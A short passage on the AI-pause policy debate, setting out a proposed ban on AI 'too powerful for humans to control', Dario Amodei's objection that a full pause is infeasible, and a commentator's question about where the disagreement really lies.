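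Some critics think slowing down is not nearly enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control", as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports. On this view, nobody should build such a model, however long it is tested.

Amodei calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead and partly because he thinks companies can build AI safely. thezvi wants him to say whether he would still oppose a pause that included every country. If he would, he disagrees with supporters of a ban mainly over whether testing and safeguards can work at all, rather than over China.
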